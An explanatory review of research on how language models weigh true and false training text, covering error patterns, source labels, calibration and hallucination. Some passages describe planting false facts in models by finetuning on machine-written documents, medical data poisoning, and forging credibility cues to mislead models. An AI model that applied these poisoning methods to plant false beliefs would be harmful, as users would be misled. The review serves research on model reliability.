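Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the effect of scattered errors. They took a network of real facts and replaced the names with invented ones, so that no model could already know the answers. They simulated writers who each knew a random 20 per cent of the facts and had a random wrong belief about each of the others, such as the wrong country. They finetuned GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on 10 million paragraphs by these writers.

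With 100 writers, the model's most likely answer was right more than 80 per cent of the time, although about 80 per cent of its training text was false. When the researchers sampled at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the writers' 20 per cent. Frequency matching predicts both results. The experiment is the best case for the model, because the researchers drew every wrong belief independently.

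Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that people who know little about a subject often share the same misconceptions, so a majority vote can fail. A model can still do well if people write mostly about what they know. In a second simulation, a writer who is right about a fraction *s* of a subject includes a fact from it with this probability:

*αs* + (1 − *α*)

*α* ranges from 0, where everyone writes about everything, to 1, where writers never mention subjects they know nothing about. True statements from a few experts can outnumber a shared misconception only if nearly everyone else stays silent. Suppose five doctors know that coughing can't stop a heart attack and 95 other people all believe that it can. At *α* = 0.9, the doctors contribute 5 true statements and the others contribute 9.5 false ones on average, so the false answer is more common. At *α* = 0.95, the false statements fall to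 4.75, and the true answer becomes slightly more common.

In the simulation, the model came close to perfect accuracy even when each writer knew only a small fraction of the facts, provided there were enough writers and they kept to their own subjects. But the researchers again seem to have drawn each writer's wrong beliefs separately, so the result doesn't show how well specialization works against a misconception that many writers share. If it does work, that is another benefit of commissioning specialists.

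### Problems solved once correctly and once wrongly

Frequency matching is only an assumption, and a model might give true statements more probability than their frequency warrants. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small models from scratch on 5,000 maths problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one set of problems. In another, a single false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem.

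For example, 3(2*x* + 5) − 4*x* simplifies to 2*x* + 15. A random error might give 2*x* + 11. A false rule, such as multiplying only the first term in a bracket, gives 2*x* + 5 here and a similar mistake in every other problem of this type.

Researchers usually test such models by comparing the probability of the correct solution with that of one wrong solution. This favours the correct one unfairly when errors can take many forms. If a model gives 0.5 to the correct solution and divides the other 0.5 among ten wrong ones, the correct solution wins each comparison by 0.5 to 0.05, even though the model gives errors half of the probability. Krestnikov instead added up every wrong solution that the error-writing program could have produced:

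share = *P*(correct) ÷ (*P*(correct) + Σ *P*(wrongᵢ))

Each problem appears once with each kind of solution, so a model that only matches frequencies scores exactly 0.5, no matter how many forms the errors can take.

| Parameters | Random errors: share of correct solution | Random errors: usual comparison | One false rule: share of correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
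| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

When the errors were random, the largest of these models gave the correct solution 9 percentage points more often than frequency matching would. The usual comparison puts this advantage at 37 points. The share of correct solutions was almost the same, 59.4 per cent, on a separately built set of problems.

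Small models are bad at the maths, which lowers their scores on this measure, so their low shares don't mean that they favoured errors. Krestnikov trained models of the same sizes on related problems with no errors. The correct solution's share was 99.7 per cent for the largest model but only 64.1 per cent for the smallest, with the rest going to wrong solutions that weren't in its training data.

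Against a single false rule, the correct solution had no advantage at any size. The shares are slightly below 50 per cent mainly because the false solutions were about half a character shorter on average, and shorter text tends to get a higher probability. When Krestnikov counted only solutions of equal length, the shares were between 46.7 and 49.3 per cent.

The difference also appeared in the models' written answers. The largest model trained with random errors solved 52.8 per cent of 500 test problems, compared with 35.5 per cent for the one trained with a false rule.

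The exception was a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a problem and left the rest of the working correct. For that rule, the largest model's figure for the correct solution was 55.6 per cent. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this, so it isn't clear which consistent errors a model treats as equal to the truth.

### Errors that follow a pattern

Many real errors fall somewhere between random mistakes and the result of one fixed rule. For example, a reader can learn to predict the errors of a party newspaper that denies every accusation against its own side and believes every accusation against the other. Krestnikov tested similar errors with larger models, of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. The program made each wrong answer by adding one of ten listed numbers to the correct result of a multiplication problem. The number it added depended on one digit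 in the problem or, in versions that are harder to learn, on the sum of two or three digits.

| How the program chose the wrong answer | Share of correct answer, 474 million parameters | 3.08 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| By one fixed rule | 49.9% | 49.3% |
| By one digit | 43.4% | 43.7% |
| By the sum of two digits | 49.2% | not tested |
| By the sum of three digits | 48.8% | not tested |

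When the model could easily learn which wrong answer to expect, the correct answer's share fell below the level of frequency matching. But the correct answer was still more probable than the wrong answer that fit the pattern. In the 474-million-parameter model, it had 65.1 per cent of the two answers' combined probability. The model put the probability it gave to neither of these on other wrong answers, so it may have become less sure of its arithmetic without moving towards the false pattern. Krestnikov's saved results are not enough to tell whether it did.

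### Swapped names in Wikipedia

Krestnikov also tried ordinary prose, using 20,000 paragraphs from the English Wikipedia. One altered version replaced each name with a random name of the same kind. Another made the same replacements throughout, so that France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo. Krestnikov trained the models on an even mixture of original and altered paragraphs, then compared the probabilities they assigned to the original and altered versions of 2,000 paragraphs they hadn't seen.

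With consistent replacements, the models favoured the original in only 45.9 to 48.7 per cent of pairs, so they showed no preference for the real geography over the invented one. With random replacements, they favoured the original in about 70 per cent. Krestnikov draws no conclusion from the random case, because even a frequency-matching model with no preference for truth would have favoured the original almost every time. A paragraph typically had eight names to replace, each with many possible substitutes, so the probability of a false version was split among many forms.

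### The compression explanation

The title of Krestnikov's paper reflects an explanation that its author has since largely given up. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, and one rule takes less space to store than thousands of exceptions. Under this explanation, a model would favour the truth over scattered errors because it has to memorise each error separately, but it would not favour the truth over a consistent falsehood, which takes no more space to store.

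If this were right, the correct solution would do better as the false system became more complicated. An earlier version of the paper reported that using two false rules instead of one raised the correct solution's success in the usual comparison from 47 to 79 per cent. But the new share didn't rise (47.9 per cent with one rule, 47.8 with two). The apparent gain came from splitting the errors' probability between two forms.

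A second test lengthened one false rule until the model had to store 64 numbers instead of one. The correct solution's share rose from 55.6 to 71.8 per cent when compared with only the wrong solution in the training text, but fell to 51.3 per cent when compared with all possible wrong solutions. Krestnikov withdrew the claim that models favour the truth more as falsehoods become harder to compress. The contrast between random errors and a consistent false rule doesn't depend on that claim.

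The contrast may not carry over fully to facts about the world. Correct answers in arithmetic follow rules, so a model can work out the answer to a problem it has never seen, but it can't work out the year a bridge opened. The extra 9 points for correct solutions may therefore not apply to dates and names, although scattered errors would still be divided among many different wrong answers. Krestnikov also makes no claims about commercial models, which are far larger than those in the paper.

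### Changing the amount of false text

Krestnikov also varied how often the false solutions appeared. When they followed one rule, a small increase in their number had a large effect on the smallest model:

| Share of training solutions that were false | Pairs in which the model favoured the false solution |
|---|---|
| 50% | 52.8% |
| 60% | 72.2% |
| 70% | 85.3% |
| 80% | 90.4% |

Random errors did less damage. With four wrong solutions for every correct one in the training text, a model that matched those frequencies would give the correct solution 20 per cent of the probability. An 86-million-parameter model gave it 36.1 per cent, or 31.4 per cent among solutions of equal length.

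In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) searched three public training collections for documents about 12 disputed or debunked medical claims. They had GPT-4o judge whether a sample of the documents supported or opposed each claim, then used the results to estimate totals. The table gives some of their figures for Dolma, the collection used to train the OLMo models. The number of opposing documents is calculated from the other two columns.

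| Claim | Documents in support | Documents against | Share in support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines cause autism | 46,000 | about 100,000 | 31% |
| 5G causes COVID | 7,000 | about 47,000 | 13% |
| Fluoride causes cancer | 5,000 | about 3,200 | 61% |
| Magnets help arthritis | 330 | about 170 | 66% |

Jia and colleagues then asked three models trained on these collections about the claims. None denied the claims about fluoride and magnets, which had the highest shares of support across the collections. For the two models examined, false answers tracked the share of supporting documents more closely than the number of supporting documents. The claim about vaccines and autism has about 140 times as many supporting documents in Dolma as the one about magnets, but it also has far more opposing ones.

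This is a correlation across only 12 claims, and the models differed in more than their training text, but it fits the idea that a false statement does the most harm when few documents contradict it. The supporting documents in Dolma came mainly from commercial health websites, personal blogs and news articles, and very rarely from peer-reviewed research. Editors check many news articles, so excluding unedited text would have left some of these documents in.

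Experiments that deliberately add false medical claims to training text can give stronger evidence of cause and effect. Jia and colleagues cite one such experiment, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber and colleagues, 2025), as evidence that even small amounts of incorrect text in pretraining can spread to a model's answers.

### Documents that agree with one another

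Other researchers have planted false facts in finished models by finetuning them on documents written by AI. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. One of their 24 false facts was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F. They used a second model to classify whether the finetuned model's answers fitted the false fact or the true one.

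One test began with poor documents that contradicted one another, supported a false fact only vaguely and had obvious signs of being machine-written. Revising the documents to agree with one another, or to state the fact more directly, made the model adopt it much more often. Making them more realistic had much less effect. This supports the idea that a falsehood influences a model because documents agree on it, though the original documents contradicted one another only on details of the same false story, rather than presenting different falsehoods.

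Slocum and colleagues also varied how many kinds of documents they used, while keeping the total at 40,000. Greater variety hardly affected the model's answers to direct questions, but it made the model apply the false fact more often in related tasks, such as estimating what a bakery spends on its ovens. A model may therefore apply a falsehood more widely if many newspapers retell it in their own words than if they reprint it word for word.

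The model generally needed between 2,000 and 10,000 documents before it adopted a false fact. It needed more for falsehoods that contradicted basic science, such as a different law of gravity. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a similar test on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, with 40 false facts. The acceptance rate rose from 8 per cent with one document per fact to 28 per cent with 100, but only to 32 per cent with 500. The two experiments used different models, documents and questions, so their thresholds aren't comparable.

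In both, the false documents came after pretraining, when the model had already learned from text that supported the truth. During pretraining, true and false documents are mixed together, so we can't tell from the figures how many false documents it would take to mislead a model trained from scratch.

### What is true and what sounds true

A model may also judge a statement by how plausible it sounds, which would help it reject obvious falsehoods but not popular misconceptions. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, using checkpoints from two model families, OLMo 3 and Apertus. Checkpoints are copies of a model saved at different points in training, and the developers of both families release them along with the training text.

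Each prompt began with claims that are obviously true or obviously false, labelled correctly. One example was that the Renaissance began in Japan, labelled "False". A model could label all of these correctly either by what is true or by what sounds true. Wen and colleagues then gave it a claim for which the two disagree:

- one of 287 surprising truths, for example that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there
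- one of 277 common misconceptions, for example that frogs are reptiles

The researchers compared the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next word. During pretraining, the models repeatedly switched between following what is true and following what sounds true. Their scores did not rise steadily, as would be expected if they were steadily learning to recognise the truth. Scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed steady over the same period.

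The switches in some of the other tests were large. On simple sums where the example answers happened to run 1, 2, 3, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model got 81 per cent right after training on 2.17 trillion tokens, none right after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7 per cent right after 2.21 trillion.

Wen and colleagues suggest that shallow and more general ways of answering compete for a model's limited capacity, and that the text in each stretch of training may determine which prevails. The developers had shuffled the text, so its average accuracy should have stayed about the same throughout training. Changes in accuracy therefore probably didn't cause the switches.

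The switches make experiments on edited text harder to interpret. Suppose a researcher trains one model with newspapers and one without, and tests both for misconceptions only at the end. One may score better just because its training stopped at a good moment. Testing several checkpoints of each model would reduce this risk.

Differences between checkpoints can also last through post-training. Wen and colleagues gave the same maths post-training to two OLMo 3 checkpoints, one that had done well across their tests and a later one that had done badly. The earlier checkpoint then answered 36.3 per cent of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, and the later one 29.8 per cent. This gain was in reasoning, and they didn't check whether a gain in recognising misconceptions would also last.

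### When fewer errors produce more wrong answers

Frequency matching gives a prediction that a text's average error rate would miss. For example, two collections might each have 100 documents on each of 1,000 questions. In the first, 30 documents on every question are wrong, each in a different way. In the second, 60 of the questions each have 80 documents that repeat the same falsehood, and every document on the other 940 questions is right.

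| | Scattered errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| False documents | 30% | 4.8% |
| Questions with a wrong most likely answer | 0 | 60 |
| Wrong answers when sampling at a temperature of 1 | 30% | 4.8% |

The second collection is six times as accurate by the first measure, but it is the only one that makes the model's most likely answers wrong. Sampling at a temperature of 1 restores its full advantage.

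Edited and unedited text both contain scattered errors, which vary between sources, and shared errors, which many sources repeat. Newspapers misspell names in different ways, but many also repeated the same false stories from defectors about Iraqi weapons. In unedited text, people forward the same false chain message about coughing thousands of times. Editing should make a model's most likely answers more truthful when it stops a falsehood from spreading, but should help much less when it corrects isolated mistakes. Those answers can depend more on how much the errors agree with one another than on how many there are.

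## Whether models learn which sources to believe

A developer would have less reason to remove unreliable text if a model could learn which authors to believe. Frequency matching counts every passage equally, but the style of a passage also helps to predict its answer. Suppose 100 passages in the training text discuss whether coughing can stop a heart attack, and 33 of them have the formal style of a hospital leaflet:

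| | True | False | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal passages | 28 | 5 | 85% |
| Casual passages | 2 | 65 | 3% |
| All passages | 30 | 70 | 30% |

A model that ignores style gives the true answer a probability of 0.3. A model that uses style gives it 0.85 after a formal question and 0.03 after a casual one. The second model can therefore learn the right answer from a collection in which most passages are wrong, but it is less likely than the first to give that answer to a casual question.

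### Authors who resemble one another

Joshi and colleagues based their 2023 account of truthfulness on this kind of inference. They call a group of authors with similar habits a persona. The BBC and *The New York Times*, for example, write in a similar style and agree on many facts. The researchers hypothesise that a model can infer which persona to imitate only if truthful authors share recognisable features.

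Joshi and colleagues first gave TruthfulQA questions to Alpaca, an early instruction-trained model, and recorded its internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) before it answered. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from the activations whether the answer would be truthful. The probe's F1 score, which balances false alarms against misses, reached about 65 per cent. They think the probe picks up the question's style or a false assumption in it. The signal is weak, because the probe's accuracy peaked at about 70 per cent, while always predicting an untruthful answer would have been right roughly 60 per cent of the time.

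In a second test, they finetuned Alpaca on TruthfulQA questions with true answers, then asked it 164 other questions from the benchmark. They repeated the test with false answers, and with ordinary trivia questions as a control.

| Finetuning | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | Another set of misconceptions, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| True answers | 74.4% | 58.0% | 59.4% |
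| False answers | 9.8% | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| Trivia | 24.4% | 15.2% | 45.3% |

The fact that blood type doesn't affect personality contains no information about the climate, so Alpaca must have learned something more general than the individual answers. Finetuning on about 160 examples worked as well as finetuning on 650, which suggests that it mostly brought out something already in the model.

Alpaca may partly have learned to deny things, since true answers in TruthfulQA often open with a denial, so its results may not show a general grasp of truth. On the 83 misconceptions from another benchmark, finetuning on true answers raised the score by only 5 points, and each score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Finetuning on false answers lowered the score by more than 23 points, so untruthfulness carried over to the new questions more clearly than truthfulness did.

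### Truthful and untruthful arithmetic

To test whether truthful authors need to share features, Joshi and colleagues trained small models from scratch on equations by invented authors. Each equation began with a label for its author, and each operation had a true meaning and a false one. For example, if the true meaning was addition and the false one subtraction, a truthful author would usually write 5 as the result for 3 and 2, and an untruthful one usually 1.

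Three authors wrote equations with all four operations. Four more authors used only three of the operations, and the researchers tested what the model would predict for them on the fourth. They compared two versions of the training text:

- **With a truthful group:** two of the three authors were reliable on every operation, and the third was unreliable on all of them.
- **Without a truthful group:** each of the three authors was reliable on only two operations, with little overlap.

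When the training text included a group of truthful authors, the model gave true answers on the fourth operation for a new author who had been reliable on the other three, and false answers for one who had been unreliable. Without such a group, it gave false answers for the reliable new author, because the most similar author in the training text was wrong about the fourth operation. Both versions of the training text contained true answers for that operation, but in the second version the authors who gave them had no feature in common.

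The models also seemed to compute both the true and the false answer before outputting one. For the most truthful new author, a probe recovered the true answer from the activations every time and the false answer 79 per cent of the time. For an unrelated operation, the rates were 46 and 24 per cent. If large models work the same way, post-training only has to change which answer they output, and a falsehood learned in pretraining may stay in the model after it stops appearing in answers.

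Every author in the experiment had a label, and the reliable ones were reliable about nearly everything. Real authors are harder to group by reliability, because the same newspaper can be accurate about council meetings and wrong about Iraqi weapons.

### Learning from a source's record

Another early experiment, in *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023), tested whether a model can learn which of two sources is more reliable. The researchers finetuned GPT-3 on text in which two invented news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting descriptions of 60 invented chatbots. For 40 of the chatbots, the text also included descriptions without a source that agreed with one of the two sources. The researchers then asked GPT-3 about the remaining 20.

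| Share of unattributed descriptions that agreed with TechNews | Answers that followed TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

Berglund and colleagues found that when TechNews was right 75% of the time, GPT-3 followed it in almost every answer, rather than in 75% of them. That test only required the model to repeat a description. When they asked it to behave as the more reliable source had described, their early results were inconclusive.

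Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, went a step further and asked whether a source's record changes what a model learns from it later. They finetuned Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, in two stages:

1. The model learned from statements that matched made-up names to famous people, along with questions and answers about those names. Each statement began with one of two random strings of letters. Statements with one string always agreed with the answers, and statements with the other never did.
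2. The model learned from new statements with the same two strings, about new names. This time there were no questions and answers to show which statements were right.

Afterwards, the model used the new statements more when they carried the reliable string. The effect was small, appeared only in models with at least a billion parameters, and grew with model size. The researchers couldn't explain why, in one test, statements with an unfamiliar string had more influence than those with the reliable one.

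Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tested strings that were imperfectly reliable. When 95 per cent of the statements carrying the good string were true, the model absorbed the false ones more than it absorbed true statements carrying the bad string. If the same happens in pretraining, a respected newspaper's rare falsehoods could do disproportionate damage, and a model could learn too little from the true statements on a disreputable website. The experiments used only toy datasets, so they don't show how large either effect would be.

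### Putting the source before the text

Developers usually discard a page's web address before pretraining, although keeping it would give the model a direct cue to the source. To train with source labels, a developer puts the page's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text. The loss excludes the label, so the model is trained to predict only the text that follows, and it can use the label to do so.

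Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested whether labeling useful text helps a model learn from data that is mostly junk. They trained models on invented biographies and measured how many bits of information about the people each model stored per parameter. A model that saw each fact 100 times stored about 1 bit per parameter without junk, but only about 0.05 bits when the data included seven junk tokens for every useful one. With the same amount of junk, putting a special token before the useful text raised this to about 0.5 bits.

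Labels can therefore help a model discount junk, even when nobody tells it which label marks the useful text. But the junk didn't contradict the biographies, so the experiment shows that labels help a model store more useful facts, not that they help it choose between true and false claims. Repeating the facts also reduced the damage from junk, which cut storage by a factor of only 1.3 when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training.

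Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens of real web pages, labelling each page with its domain. They dropped the labels for the last 10 per cent of training so that the model would also work without them, and compared it with models trained without any labels.

| Training | Average of ten tests | TruthfulQA |
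|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55.7 | 35.2 |
| Standard, with a stricter quality filter | 56.0 | 37.8 |
| Standard, with 50 per cent more text | 56.7 | 37.8 |
| With web domains | 56.7 | 38.5 |

The labelled model matched the average score of the model trained on 50% more text without labels. This is one of the few studies of source labels to measure truthfulness, with TruthfulQA among its ten tests. The TruthfulQA score rose by 3.3 points with labels, but with 817 questions each score has a margin of error of about 3.3 points either way, and the researchers trained each model only once. Training on more text without labels raised the score nearly as much. The result is encouraging but too small to show that labels make a model more truthful.

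Random strings worked just as well as the real domain names. Gao and colleagues infer that labels help by showing the model which pages belong together. They suggest the model may learn to give more weight to useful groups, or may organise its knowledge better without learning which groups are useful.

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), who also worked on the Swiss experiment on removing news, tested more kinds of label in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu. Labelling text with full web addresses raised the average score on nine general tests from 46.7 to 47.8 when the prompt included five worked examples, but only from 46.7 to 46.9 when it included none. They couldn't reproduce the gain that Gao and colleagues had reported, possibly because they used different data and test software.

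A follow-up by Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), *Beyond URLs*, repeated the more successful runs and added others:

| Text placed before each page | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Educational score, rounded to a whole number | 46.6 |
| The same five meaningless tokens every time | 47.1 |
| Web domain | 47.2 |
| Educational score in finer steps | 47.3 |
| Full web address | 47.7 |

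Neither study tested truthfulness, and the scores give little reason to think the gains come from the identity of the source. The domain did only 0.1 points better than five tokens that were the same for every page. The full address did better still, but the end of an address often summarises the page, which gives information about its subject rather than its reliability.

Probes showed that models trained with full web addresses had clearer internal representations of writing style and educational score. A model could use these cues to recognise a reliable source, but a high educational score mostly means that a page resembles teaching material.

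Labels are also limited because a web domain identifies where the crawler found a page, which may not be where the text came from. Chinese government news republished on a machinery manufacturer's website would carry the manufacturer's label, and a *New York Times* article copied to a blog would carry the blog's. None of these studies addresses this problem.

### Copying the signs of reliability

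If editing gives text a recognisable style, a model can learn to follow passages in that style, which can help it even on claims that no editor checked. But a writer can copy the style without checking anything. Suppose someone adds 30 false passages to the coughing example, all written in the style of a hospital leaflet. The formal passages now include 28 true and 35 false ones, so the probability of the true answer after a formal question falls from 0.85 to 0.44. The model would have been safer if it had never learned to rely on the style, at least on formal questions where the forgeries outnumber the honest leaflets.

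Source labels are just as easy to imitate. Gao and colleagues gave the labelled model test questions with different web addresses in front of them. On a test of common sense, it scored 60.9 per cent with the address of a real trivia website, 54.7 with no address and 53.6 with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Made-up addresses, such as factquizmaster.com, also slightly raised its average score across the ten tests, from 56.7 to 57.2. These addresses had no record of accuracy, so the model was responding to how they looked.

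The names of institutions have a similar effect on finished chat models. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 models pairs of tables that disagreed about a fictional person, building or product. They attributed the tables to invented sources, such as a newspaper called the Melvidra News Press or a social media user, and measured how much this changed the probability of an answer:

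source preference = *P*(answer with sources named) − *P*(answer with no sources)

If a model gives an answer a probability of 50 per cent without sources, and 65 per cent when a newspaper supports it and a social media user opposes it, its preference for the newspaper is 15 percentage points. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to either private individuals or social media users. None of the sources existed, so the models could only have been responding to the type of name.

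Repetition overrode this preference. When the same social media user's table appeared twice, all the models favoured it over the government's, with an average shift of 30 points. Two tables from two different users had a similar effect (34 points). Naming both users above a single table shifted the preference by only 6 points, so repeating the claim mattered much more than a second person's support. Scripted government news appears under newspapers' names and repeats the same claims, so it benefits from both cues.

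Telling models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually didn't restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues did better by finetuning a small model to give the same answer with and without the repeated table. Together with a prompt about credibility, this reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79 per cent.

A model can also have accurate information about a source's reliability and fail to use it. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes a benchmark, Learn2Discern, that separates this failure from misjudging the source. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) shows the failure in two models. They were given multiple-choice questions with a predictor's advice and told how often the predictor was right. With four options, advice that is right 25 per cent of the time is no better than chance, and advice that is never right should rule an answer out.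 Both models still moved towards the suggested answer in both cases.

Models can still draw on an unreliable source after being told to ignore it. *The SMeL Test* (2025) gave models this instruction when asking them to summarise two articles. When the reliable article came from Reuters and the unreliable one from an unknown source, the unreliable one still influenced 43 per cent of summaries by Llama 3.3 70B and 24 per cent by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

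*Brand-as-Memory* (2026) found that models that process both images and text treat some news brands as more credible than others, and warned that forgers could exploit this to make other content seem trustworthy. All of these tests used finished models that read the sources in the prompt, so they can't show whether the preferences came from pretraining or post-training, or how much a source's name affects what a model learns during pretraining.

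### Whether a model needs unreliable text for contrast

A model trained only on reliable text would have fewer falsehoods to repeat, but it might never learn what distinguishes a reliable source. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a small artificial setting with no differences in style. Each training example stated two facts, such as a country's capital and a politician's nationality. In a share *ρ* of the examples both facts were true, and in the rest both were random. A model that recognises whether the first fact is true can predict the second better.

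With many possible answers, the average saving in loss from recognising the truth of the first fact approaches:

*H* = −*ρ* log₂ *ρ* − (1 − *ρ*) log₂(1 − *ρ*)

| Share of examples that are true | Saving per second fact |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit |
| 90% | 0.47 bits |
| 99% | 0.08 bits |
| 100% | 0 |

If every example is true, training gives no reward for telling truth from falsehood. But a small amount of false text may be enough for models to learn the difference. In the main experiments, where only 1 per cent of the examples were false, the models first memorised the facts and then, over a longer period, learned to separate true examples from false ones.

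The researchers also tried training on true examples alone, which is the most direct test of the contrast argument. The result depended on the model's design. The simplest model still learned to separate true from false. But when they also trained the part that decides which earlier words to use, the model soon learned to ignore the first fact, and it couldn't handle false examples.

The false facts in these experiments were random, scattered errors. "True" meant the most common answer for each subject, so a widely shared falsehood would have counted as true. The method also needs true statements to appear near other true ones. As evidence that this happens in real text, Ravfogel and colleagues report that events labelled "certain-false" appear together in the same news articles about twice as often as chance would predict. This is weak evidence that false claims cluster, because the label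 usually means that the article presents an event as not having happened, as in "the bridge did not collapse", which can be accurate.

The closest experiment with real web text concerned offensive language. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of cleaned web text plus increasing amounts from 4chan, up to 25 per cent. With more 4chan text, the models wrote more offensive text but became better at recognising it. Probes showed a clearer internal representation of offensiveness, although average accuracy rose by only about one percentage point.

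This made the problem easier to correct afterwards. Li and colleagues adjusted the models' activations to steer them away from offensive language as they generated text. With this adjustment, models trained on some 4chan text were less offensive than the one trained on none, and training data with about 10 per cent 4chan text worked best. If falsehoods worked the same way, removing all unreliable text could improve a base model but make the assistant worse after post-training.

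False text may not affect models in the same way as offensive text. Offensive text often contains recognisable words, but a false sentence can look just like a true one, as with "the bridge opened in 1923" and "the bridge opened in 1932". To find out, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with text known to be false in place of 4chan.

Removing unreliable websites also wouldn't remove every falsehood, because edited articles quote the claims they debunk. For example, the American Heart Association's article on cough CPR repeats the claim and explains why it is wrong. Joshi and colleagues suggest that labels from fact-checking websites could help a model group true and false statements. Debunking articles set false claims against true ones, but they show less of how unreliable authors write, so a model trained only on them might recognise a familiar falsehood and still be misled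 by a new one.

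## What edited text predicts about calibration

A model trained on edited text might give more true answers and still be a poor guide to which of them are true. Calibration matters even if the number of errors stays the same, because a user who knows that an answer has only a 60 per cent chance of being right can check it before relying on it.

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into groups by confidence, then compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) gives the formula:

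ECE = Σ (|*B*ᵢ| ÷ *n*) × |accuracy(*B*ᵢ) − confidence(*B*ᵢ)|

Here *n* is the number of answers and |*B*ᵢ| is the number in group *i*. Suppose a model gives ten answers:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 10 points |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 20 points |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15. A second model that gives every answer 60 per cent confidence and also gets six right has an ECE of 0. It is better calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user tell right answers from wrong ones. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, compare such a model to a weather forecaster who gives the annual average chance of rain every day.

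In this formula, confidence is the probability a model assigns to its answer, which can differ from the confidence it expresses in words. A model may give 1932 a probability of 0.3 and still write "The bridge opened in 1932", which sounds certain.

### Confidence in a popular falsehood

Pretraining pushes a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its training text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason base models are often well calibrated.

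But matching the text isn't the same as matching the facts. The earlier example of scattered and shared errors had two collections, each with 100 documents on each of 1,000 questions. If a model matches the frequencies and always gives its most likely answer, its calibration is:

| | Scattered errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 1,000 | 940 |
| Confidence when right | 70% | 100% |
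| Confidence when wrong | no wrong answers | 80% |
| ECE | 0.30 | 0.048 |

The first model is always right but too unsure. The second has a much lower ECE, although it repeats 60 falsehoods with 80 per cent confidence.

Removing scattered errors should therefore make a model justifiably more confident. But if editors let a shared falsehood through and leave out the text that contradicts it, the model also becomes more confident in the falsehood. If the number of passages saying that coughing stops a heart attack rose from 70 in 100 to 95 in 100, the model's confidence in that false answer would rise from 0.70 to 0.95.

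### Facts that appear only once

A base model can also make false statements that nobody wrote. Researchers call a model's plausible falsehoods hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala proved that a calibrated base model must hallucinate sometimes, even if its training text contains no errors.

Their main example is a sentence reporting that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. No rule tells a model who ate what, so it can know this only from a report. The theorem covers arbitrary facts of this kind and makes four assumptions:

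1. The training documents are independent random samples from a source that doesn't change, and each contains at most one such fact.
2. Every statement in them is true.
3. Possible false statements far outnumber true ones.
4. The training text gives no clue to which unseen statements are true, so all of them are equally likely to be.

The second assumption only simplifies the mathematics, and the result also holds without it. Here, a model is "calibrated" if the statements it generates with a given probability each have, on average, that same probability of appearing in real text. This is hard to measure because people can word the same fact in so many ways.

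The argument starts from an old statistical method that uses the number of facts seen only once to estimate how often new facts will appear. Suppose three of ten news reports are about the same storm, three give the same election result, and the other four each describe a different car accident. Four of the ten reports contain a fact that appears only once, so about 40 per cent of further reports should contain a fact that isn't in the first ten.

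A calibrated model therefore has to reserve about 40 per cent of its probability for statements it hasn't seen. It can't tell which of them are true, and nearly all of them are false, so nearly all of the reserved probability goes to falsehoods. With at least 99 per cent probability over the choice of training documents:

hallucination rate ≥ *M* − miscalibration − 300*F*/*H* − 7/√*n*

*M* is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by *n*, the number of documents. *F* is the number of true facts of this kind and *H* the number of possible false ones. Suppose a collection has a million documents, 200,000 of them contain a fact found nowhere else, the model's miscalibration is 0.03, and there are a million falsehoods for every truth:

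0.20 − 0.03 − 0.0003 − 0.007 = 0.163

At least 16 per cent of the model's statements of this kind will be false. Correcting errors in the text doesn't change this minimum, because it depends on how often facts appear.

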